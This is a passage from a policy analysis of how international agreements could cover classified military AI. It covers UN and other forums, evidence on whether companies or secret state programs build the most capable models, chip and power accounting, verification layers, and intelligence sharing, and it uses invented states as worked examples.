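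It also did not lead the United States to support a similar demand at the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine states that voted against the resolution, according to the UN's record of the session. The vote suggests that these governments prefer to make such promises on their own terms. It does not show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons, since they may have objected to other parts of the resolution or to the forum.

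### Do any of these forums cover the development of classified models?

Some of the texts, including the Political Declaration, apply to development as well as use. In resolution 80/58, the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, from pre-design to decommissioning, as Argüello (2026) points out in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*.

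Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an older and binding rule, requires a party that studies or develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States is not a party, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. The article does not require a state to publish the result, and it probably does not apply to a general-purpose model before someone decides to build a weapon with it.

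In the invented state of Velmora, the military data center Eastholm trained one large model on classified data. The armed forces use the model to write software, translate intercepted messages and suggest targets to officers. Velmora could endorse the Political Declaration, sign the REAIM recommendations, attend the exchanges in Geneva and keep a human in charge of every major operation, all without mentioning Eastholm's 40,000 chips.

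If Velmora later put the model into a drone that chose its own targets, an instrument under the CCW might restrict the drone. Other states could then have grounds to ask how Velmora tested the drone and how an operator could stop it. They would have no comparable grounds to ask how much compute Eastholm used, or whether the same model could help with cyberattacks or with designing more capable AI.

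### Voluntary transparency among militaries

Some participants in these talks want armed forces to share more information voluntarily. The Secretary-General encouraged states to consider regional confidence-building measures for military AI. Argüello, who works at the security policy group NPSGlobal Foundation, proposes more detailed measures based on nuclear practice. Each state would keep an inventory of the models it uses for military functions, with their versions, suppliers and audit records. States could also review one another's national frameworks, exchange practices on testing and legal review, and set up points of contact for serious incidents.

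Her package would not require states to disclose sensitive capabilities, and cooperation could begin with the least sensitive subjects. The inventory is mainly for the state's own use. It would still help with a later reporting agreement, because a defense ministry cannot declare models it has never recorded.

Argüello makes a case for cooperation that does not depend on trust. She argues that states which know little about each other's systems may struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate act. She also expects most armed forces to buy AI rather than develop it, which may leave them dependent on suppliers they cannot properly supervise. Shared procedures and contract guidance could reduce both problems for rivals as well as allies.

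The obvious objection to reporting is secrecy, because an adversary could use a shared list of the models in a country's targeting systems to choose which suppliers to hack and whose training data to corrupt. States can avoid this by exchanging only policies and procedures, which may help armed forces avoid accidents. But such an exchange gives reviewers almost no evidence about how capable the models are or how much compute went into them, and a state with a large secret program can describe its testing policy as easily as a state with no program.

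The Secretary-General's report also recorded some states' concern that the many efforts outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the talks and undermine more inclusive ones. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the June exchanges could grow into a permanent forum that brings these efforts together. Governments could regularly exchange reports there, but the United States and Russia voted against holding even the first three-day meeting.

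## Is the most capable AI built by companies or in classified programs?

The lack of military declarations matters more if a government agency, rather than a company, builds the most capable AI. If companies build it, a report on commercial work still covers the most capable models, and what reviewers miss is mostly copies adapted for military use. If a defense or intelligence agency has a better model, the same report covers only the second-best models, and its readers will underestimate what the state can do.

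Public evidence strongly suggests that companies, rather than classified programs, build the most capable AI in the United States. The evidence for China suggests the same, but there is much less of it.

### Four kinds of work that a commercial report can miss

| Kind of work | What a report on commercial work would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial model that an agency runs on a classified network | The model's training compute and its results in public tests | What the agency uses it for, which tools and data it connects, and any accidents |
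| A commercial model that an agency or company trains further on classified data | The original model | The adapted copy's abilities and the extra training |
| A company's unreleased internal model | Everything, if the duty to report begins with training | Everything, if the duty begins with release |
| A frontier model that a state trains from scratch | Nothing | The data center, the training run, the model and the methods behind it |

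Classified networks are cut off from the public internet and used by cleared staff. Copying a commercial model onto one does not change the model's weights, so test results for the commercial version remain a fair guide to its abilities. Those results become less reliable once an agency connects the model to an intelligence database or lets it run its own code, because the model can then do things that the public chatbot cannot.

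Further training changes the weights, and a copy trained on records of past cyber operations might become far better at breaking into networks but no better at chemistry. The extra training would probably fall below a reporting threshold set in compute, as with fine-tuning under the EU AI Act.

An internal model may have no connection with any government. Companies hold models back to test them, to save on running costs or to use them in their own research, and ordinary trade secrecy is enough to keep them hidden. A reviewer who finds signs of an unreported model therefore cannot assume it is military.

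Velmora trained a model from scratch at Eastholm, its military data center. Only a program that does this could put a state's own developers ahead of the companies in every capability.

### Who owns the computing power?

A frontier model needs a very large number of chips, so chip ownership is a good clue to who could train one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that came into use between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest had mixed owners.

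In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million. Another Oak Ridge machine still led in June 2023. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated $7 billion of hardware. Over the period, the best company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the best public-sector ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the companies' lead would grow almost sixfold in five years.

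The dataset comes from public sources and covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think they may have understated the shift to companies, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. This is persuasive for open scientific machines such as Summit, but a classified machine that nobody announced would be missing from the dataset.

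Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, instead starts from chip sales and estimates who bought the chips. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This method is less likely to miss a secret buyer, since the chipmaker would still record the revenue. But Epoch might attribute the chips to a middleman or to its "Other" category, which includes smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips and the US national laboratories. Epoch also notes that "sovereign AI" projects, supported by governments outside the United States, made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these projects.

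Neither count rules out a large secret program. Pilz and colleagues found computing power equal to about a million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, across the United States, China and the European Union. If their count covered 10 to 20 percent of the true total, that total was equal to roughly 5 to 10 million H100s. A second Colossus would have been only 2 to 4 percent of it.

Governments can also rent chips. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's, so its figures wouldn't show whether a defense agency was renting them either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) begins to separate users from owners, but only for five leading AI developers. The ownership figures therefore show that companies own most of the hardware, but are weaker evidence of who uses it.

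### What do companies and the Pentagon spend?

Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division more than $100 billion, according to Pilz and colleagues. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing and secure infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, under a plan it calls the "AI Arsenal initiative" (Edwards, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, 2026).

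The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reviewed the same budget documents and counted $46 billion: $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centers (including secure rooms for classified data), and $4.2 billion for related equipment. It also found $2.4 billion for classified "AI deterrence" programs. RIA Novosti belongs to a rival government, but its largest figure matches the American reports.

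On these numbers, two companies planned to spend about four times as much in 2025 as the Pentagon requested for 2027. The comparison understates the companies' advantage, because the Pentagon's figure is for two years later and the cost of leading AI supercomputers has roughly doubled every year.

Even so, the $29.5 billion request would be a sharp change. Pilz and colleagues project that, if past trends continue, the hardware for the world's leading AI supercomputer will cost about $25 billion in June 2027. The Pentagon could afford that hardware if Congress approved the full request and the department concentrated the money on one supercomputer.

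The department does not seem to be planning a long training run in its data centers. FedScoop describes secure data centers for the whole joint force, at a time when the department is trying to fit commercial models into battle management, threat detection and supply chains. Running models for large numbers of staff takes many chips, which would then not be available for training. The funding is also uncertain. DefenseScoop reported that about $350 billion of the $1.45 trillion defense request depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. That portion includes large sums for AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, and Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense spending panel, was skeptical of relying on reconciliation.

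But if the department builds the data centers, it will own enough chips to train large models itself. Anyone who relies on today's spending gap in a long-lived agreement should recheck the gap every year or two.

### Commercial models on classified networks

The Pentagon's purchases are stronger evidence than its budget, because they show which models it wants for secret work. In February 2026, only Anthropic's models were available in classified settings, through other companies, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. Fortune (2026) reported that the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud division supplied the infrastructure under a 2024 deal. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro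 and in its attack on Iran.

In May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data. The department called all eight "frontier" AI companies, though Nvidia and Oracle are better known for chips and cloud services than for models.

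*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of earlier contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for up to $200 million, and these became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Together, the four contracts would have paid for about 11 percent of the hardware in Colossus, which is enough to adapt existing models but hardly enough to train several new frontier models.

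OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the terms for classified use. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI runs them only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and controls its safety systems, including classifiers it can update. It says it does not supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

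If OpenAI follows these terms, reports on its commercial models should be a reasonable guide to what the military has. The company would also know a good deal about how the models behave in secret work, but its cleared employees could not tell foreign reviewers. The published terms exclude the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new agreement. These agencies are among the most likely to want a heavily adapted model, and OpenAI has not promised to publish any agreement with them.

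Outsiders cannot easily confirm even the contract terms that do exist. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document from the lawsuit included a request for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, and that it had rejected the wording, which is not in the signed contract. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final version, but withdrew that statement hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but The Intercept could not settle the matter even with the lawsuit, and a foreign reviewer would have less to go on.

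The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is perhaps the best evidence that its classified work relies on commercial models. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply chain risk and began to remove its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by September it had moved about 90 percent of the classified work to other suppliers (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Users of the Maven targeting system had switched to models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said the department had been wrong to rely on one model, because its developer might fall behind the frontier.

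The department chose other commercial models as replacements, though a better model of its own would have been an obvious choice if it had one. Its technology chief also described companies as setting the frontier. An agency could still keep a small secret program away from Maven's many users, so the episode is better evidence about what the military has for general use than about the most secret projects.

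One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to email. This makes the comparison weaker evidence about the model's capability than it sounds, because a good model with poor tools would lead to the same complaint.

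### Training commercial models on classified data

James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the models had been used to answer questions about classified material but had not been trained on it. A defense official speaking on background expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. The Pentagon did not comment.

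The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on the same report, adds that developers would combine a copy of the model with the classified data in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The department first wanted to test the method on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

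The report rests mainly on one official's account of plans, so it does not show that the training has begun. If it has, the resulting models are partly commercial and partly classified. The company could report the original model in full but might not be allowed to mention the copy trained on classified data. The training would also put information from surveillance reports or battlefield assessments into the copy's weights. The government would have a good reason to refuse outside testing of the copy, because a tester might extract the secrets with well-chosen questions.

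### Could a secret American program be ahead?

The US government publishes its total intelligence spending, roughly $100 billion a year, but not how it divides the money. A system the size of Colossus could fit into that budget. A $25 billion system would take a quarter of it and leave less for satellites, staff and other programs, though money for classified defense projects outside the intelligence budget could cover part of the cost.

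Some unclassified spending is also hard to track. The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside normal procurement rules. Poulson, a researcher who writes a newsletter on military contracts, says these agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. Adding up published contracts will therefore underestimate how much the Pentagon spends on AI.

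Government laboratories have the staff and experience to run very large computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 AMD chips and is used for classified work on nuclear weapons. Its existence is public knowledge, and it has topped the public ranking of the world's supercomputers. El Capitan shows that a government laboratory can run secret work on a machine that everyone knows about, but also that the government saw no need to hide this one.

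The best reason for caution is that intelligence agencies have secretly been ahead of public researchers before. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, about four years before Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman publicly invented essentially the same one. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997. The NSA also knew by the mid-1970s of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990.

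Those discoveries needed a few gifted mathematicians and very little equipment, but a frontier model needs chips, electricity and hundreds of specialists, and most such specialists work for companies. The comparison fits training methods better than it fits models. A small secret team might find a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, and ownership and spending figures would not reveal it. The agency could then reach the frontier with a much smaller computer.

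The evidence supports about 95 percent confidence that no US agency has trained a general-purpose model more capable than the companies' best, including their unreleased ones. That number is a judgment, because nobody can measure how often such secrets stay hidden. Confidence that agencies are not ahead should be much lower for narrow tasks such as code-breaking or analyzing spy satellite images, where they have data that no company can buy.

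### How much is known about China?

China had about 15 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, and the United States had about 75 percent. The Chinese figures are harder to interpret because announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, and some computing zones give only a combined total for several data centers.

Secrecy has probably increased. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing firms and centers because of concerns about military use. China stopped submitting machines to the public ranking of supercomputers in 2022. American export controls on AI chips then gave owners another reason to keep quiet, especially if they held smuggled chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 chips in 2024.

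They argue that this secrecy has hardly affected their coverage, which stayed at 10 to 20 percent of the Chinese total estimated by IDC, a market research firm. But IDC has no special access to information about military data centers, and the percentage would look just as stable if both counts missed the same classified machines.

In China, a reviewer also learns less from knowing that a company trained a model. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips that companies based there bought, and Epoch warns that it does not mean government ownership. But under the policy of military-civil fusion, the state encourages civilian firms to share technology with the armed forces, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work. A Chinese developer could give the military a model, or help adapt it, without a contract that outsiders would ever see, so the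 reviewer would not know who uses the model or in what form.

The best argument against a separate Chinese military frontier is that China has few AI chips. Pilz and colleagues found the equivalent of 110,000 H100s there, which suggests a true total of about 550,000 to 1.1 million, given the share they estimate their data covers. A secret program the size of Colossus would have needed between 18 and 36 percent of that total. Losing those chips would have hurt Chinese companies and the country's effort to catch up in commercial AI. The government might accept that in a crisis, and a program of that size would need a smaller share as China made more of its own chips.

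There is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the strongest Chinese models come from companies. No public evidence supports a useful estimate of how far the Chinese military has adapted these models or how much of the companies' computing power it uses.

### What could move the frontier into classified programs?

The answer could change if developers stopped releasing their best models. A company might decide that a model is too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and offer it only to vetted customers. Defense and intelligence agencies would be among the first, both to protect their own networks and to attack others. The model would still be commercial, and an agreement that covers training would still require a declaration. But the government would have a strong reason to classify the test results, because they would show which systems are vulnerable, and the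 declaration might then include only a name and a compute figure.

A state could go further and take control of a developer, or buy exclusive rights to its models. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that the US government has little need to do so while several companies compete, since it could punish one supplier and turn to others. It would be more tempted if one company had a long lead.

A government that barred ordinary customers from using the most capable AI would have to replace their money with a large amount of tax revenue. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment buys more computing power, better models attract more users, and those users bring in further investment. Excluding ordinary customers would break that cycle. If past growth continued, the hardware for a leading supercomputer would cost about $50 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. China's government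 has more direct means of control over its companies, but it would have to pay the same costs.

If an agreement exempts defense work, a company and its government can easily exempt a commercial project by signing a contract that makes it a defense project. In the United States, the company would need a willing government agency to do this, because Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it.

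Whether a company and its government would relabel a training run as defense work depends on how demanding the agreement is. A light questionnaire such as the Hiroshima framework would give them little reason to do so. An agreement that capped the size of training runs, or that exposed training methods to foreign rivals, would give both a reason to sign a defense contract. The company would then have to restrict the work to cleared staff, which would exclude many foreign researchers, and it could not openly sell the resulting model without bringing it back under the agreement. Relabeling therefore suits models that are valuable for internal use, such as one that helps to design better AI. The company might also apply what it learned from a classified run to its next commercial model, if the government let it.

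Velmora's commercial data center Northport has 100,000 chips and did two large training runs in a year. Suppose its owner arranges for the defense ministry to sponsor the second run. Velmora's next report would list only one run. A reviewer could still ask what the chips did for the rest of the year, but the answer "defense work" would end the inquiry. If the owner also leased half the chips to the ministry, and the agreement exempted those too, the report would list 50,000 chips and one run. Those figures are consistent with each other, so a reviewer could detect the change only by comparing them with the previous year's. An agreement could make such changes harder to hide by requiring states to declare every transfer of chips from civilian to defense use, even if states didn't have to report what happened to the chips afterward.

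## Could a state hide a frontier-scale AI program?

If an agreement requires states to declare military AI, a state with an undeclared program would have to hide it from other governments. That would be very difficult at the scale of today's largest commercial developers, which need hundreds of thousands of scarce chips and as much electricity as a city. But outsiders might miss a program with tens of thousands of chips, and they cannot completely rule out one with 100,000.

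A state with an exempt program does not need to hide the building that houses its chips, because other governments may know where the building is without knowing what the chips are being used for.

### What outsiders can observe

Very few companies can make AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Monitors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace because no one keeps a central record of them.

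A large data center is also visible from above. Its chips turn electricity into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the massive chillers that remove it are hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and would fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out.

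In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this single study and on the assumption that nobody has tried to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images.

Construction leaves records too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news and satellite images, then estimate capacity from permits and company disclosures. A defense ministry has much less reason to publish such documents. Even for commercial sites, Epoch AI's map covered only an estimated 15 percent of delivered AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The project concentrates on the largest sites, so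 the other 85 percent was not necessarily secret.

Finally, people who work on a secret program may reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. But a large staff does not guarantee a leak, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed, and using AI for more of the engineering could reduce the number of people who know about the program.

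### How much power would 100,000 chips need?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Google's data center in Nebraska comes close to this. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site had computing power equal to 199,000 H100s in September 2026 and 237 MW of power for its computers, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

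A secret program with 100,000 H100s would be about half the size of Google's Omaha site. It would need less than a fifth of the power of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, which TechSpot reports as roughly 691 MW. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100s within two years. By that standard, a program with 100,000 chips would be serious but well behind the frontier.

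Armed forces have power sources of this size. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One of the largest could supply the 130 MW without drawing on the civilian grid. Monitors therefore cannot treat normal grid records as proof that a state has no secret data center.

But the chips would give off the same heat whatever powered them. Clymer's software found every data center above 10 MW, and this site would be 13 times that size, at 130 MW. Heat and cooling are therefore better evidence than electricity records for a military site, although neither shows that the computers inside are AI chips. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and it probably missed some. Cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of steady power.

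### What more efficient training does to thresholds

These figures will change as algorithms and chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If both trends continue, the power needed to train a model of fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 a year. A model that needs 130 MW today would need about 27 MW in a year and less than 6 MW in two years, which is below the size at which Clymer's test was reliable.

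The 4.8-fold figure is a rough average, and a state would match it only with the newest chips and methods. Even so, it shows why an agreement cannot set a threshold once and leave it there. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a stated amount of compute, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. With H100s that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and stay 40 percent busy, a 90-day run would need:

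- about 320 chips and 0.4 MW to reach 10²⁴ operations;
- about 320,000 chips and 420 MW to reach 10²⁷ operations.

Satellites could help enforce the higher limit but would be almost useless for enforcing the lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, monitors will lose the ability to find hidden chips before the ability to track new chips or supervise known sites.

How quickly a threshold must fall depends on the agreement's purpose. If the goal is to track the best models of the day, monitors can concentrate on the largest projects, because developers with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too. If the goal is to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to drop as training such a model takes less compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could stop this development indefinitely. They see verification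 as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

### Chip accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. A large training run does not need one large site, because a developer can spread it over several data centers, as Google did with Gemini, and a chip count covers all of them.

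Monitors would count the chips a state had made or imported, then subtract those it had exported, lost or scrapped and those it declared it still had. The state would have to explain any remainder. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium and call the result "material unaccounted for".

Suppose an invented state, Tarvonia, makes all its own AI chips. Each margin below contains the true figure 95 percent of the time.

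| Item | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 2,000,000 | ±60,000 |
| Exported | 600,000 | ±12,000 |
| Lost or scrapped | 100,000 | ±30,000 |
| Declared stock | 1,270,000 | ±13,000 |
| Remainder | 30,000 | ±69,000 |

If the errors are independent, the margin for the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(60,000² + 12,000² + 30,000² + 13,000²) ≈ 69,000.

The true remainder could be between zero and about 99,000 chips. Tarvonia may have declared all its chips, or it may have a hidden cluster that could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The production figure of two million chips is accurate to within 3 percent, a margin of 60,000 chips, which would fill a large data center.

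If inspectors at the factories improved the records enough to cut the production margin to 1 percent, the margin for the remainder would fall to about 40,000 chips, and the largest cluster that could lie within it would fall to about 70,000. Most of the uncertainty would then come from lost and scrapped chips, so inspectors would reduce it more by watching old chips being destroyed than by recounting new ones.

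Public figures for the real world are much less precise. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

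That is ten times as many chips as the program in the power example, so public data cannot rule out such a program. But most of those million chips probably sit in ordinary businesses that nobody has surveyed, so the figure is not a measure of secret activity. To build the program, one state would have to gather a tenth of them without its suppliers or rivals noticing. Monitors with access to chipmakers' sales records could also trace many more of the chips.

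If every new chip reliably went into a monitored facility, detection would get easier over time. Monitors would only have to search for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began, and those would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. A cheating state would have to defeat every layer in use. The table adds the closest matching estimates of feasibility and preparation time from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

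| Layer | How it would work | Readiness according to Baker and colleagues | Nearest estimate of feasibility and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Serious security problems; existing chips may need replacing | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Medium, 2–5 years |
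| Sensors beside chips | Meters record power use, which analysts compare with the declared work | Would fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | High, 1–3 years |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear | High, under 1 year |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and well tried; effectiveness unclear | High, under 1 year |
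| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Well tried; hard for other states to check | High, under 1 year |

A "high" rating means the method faces no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means it needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably finish in a year. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, who made the estimates in 2024, have low confidence in most of them. They also assumed worldwide political commitment comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the years should be counted from the start of such an effort, not from the date of the paper.

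The ratings also measure how easily states could set up a method, not how often it would detect cheating. Satellite surveillance is rated "high, under 1 year", yet Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would reliably find secret data centers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

The three technical layers are most useful at sites that a state has already declared, since somebody has to install the devices and read them. For hidden sites, Baker and colleagues suggest chips or servers that block work that breaks the rules. For example, a chip might slow down unless it regularly received a new license, which would make it of little use in a secret data center. But whoever issued the licenses might also be able to disable another country's computers, and few defense ministries would accept that risk in a classified program. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several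 parties to approve any such action.

For now, monitors who suspect a hidden program would have to rely mainly on chip records, people and intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

### What runs inside a known military site?

Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining how its owner uses it. For exempt programs, determining the use is the harder problem. Velmora's military data center, Eastholm, has 40,000 chips, which would draw 52 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts each. Other governments would probably find it in satellite images, and Velmora might not even deny that it exists.

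An analyst could estimate Eastholm's maximum computing output from its power supply. With equipment as efficient as that at Google's Omaha site today, 52 MW would support about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that Omaha will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028. At that efficiency, 52 MW would support about 120,000. Eastholm could therefore perform between roughly 5.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, depending on the age of its chips, if they ran at full speed 40 percent of the time.

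A reviewer can use this ceiling to rule out that Eastholm did a run of 10²⁸ operations by itself, but cannot tell from it whether the site trained anything. The chips might spend the year running a commercial model for Velmora's officers, or simulating nuclear weapons, as El Capitan does.

Inspectors could use measurements taken inside the site to distinguish training from other work, but only with the owner's help. Scher and Thiergart consider power readings alone easy for a capable state to falsify. The readings become more reliable if an inspector first examines the code and records how the chips behave while running it. Velmora would be very unlikely to allow this at Eastholm, because the code might reveal what its intelligence services know.

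Scher and Thiergart favor a less intrusive check that inspectors could probably introduce with existing technology. Technicians would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to work together on a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. This could suit a ministry that only wants to run finished models, though the slow connections could hamper work with video. Changes in training methods might also weaken the check.

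Even this check requires inspectors to enter the building. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspecting data centers that run classified networks would be politically difficult. If an agreement exempts Eastholm, inspectors have no right to enter it, and other governments have to rely on their own intelligence.

### How does intelligence reach reviewers?

States watch one another through "national technical means", their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, and through human sources. An international review body usually has none of these. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Baker and colleagues think states are unlikely to let such a body do its own spying, because that would expose every member to a new intelligence risk.

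A government can brief the body's staff in private, show evidence to its governing board, or publish what it knows. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board called for a special inspection, which North Korea refused. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, near Qom. American officials said they had known about it for years.

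Governments wait because disclosing intelligence can end their access to its source. A rival that learns its messages have been read will change its codes, and if the disclosed information was known to only six people, it will investigate them. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma" in their 2019 article of that name. They argue that an international body can ease it by acting on intelligence while keeping it confidential. Using records of disclosures to the IAEA, they found that after the agency strengthened its protections, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

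An AI review body would need similar protections, such as secure storage and a small staff whom the intelligence services trust. Relying on national intelligence would give the best-informed states considerable influence, as Carnegie and Carson recognize. A government could report a rival's secret data center and say nothing about an ally's. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. That works less well when both want to stay silent, for instance because each has exempt programs it would rather not discuss.

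Reviewers also have to check what they receive. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The agency could show this because it had the documents, whereas a body that receives only a summary with the source removed has much less to check.

Classified AI work is especially hard to review. Governments can share a satellite image of Eastholm's cooling towers fairly safely, because everyone knows that satellites exist and companies sell similar pictures. But evidence that Eastholm has trained a model, or of what the model can do, would more likely come from an engineer at the site or an intercepted message, and governments would be far more reluctant to share it.

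## What have states declared about their weapons under START, the Vienna Document and the UN Register?

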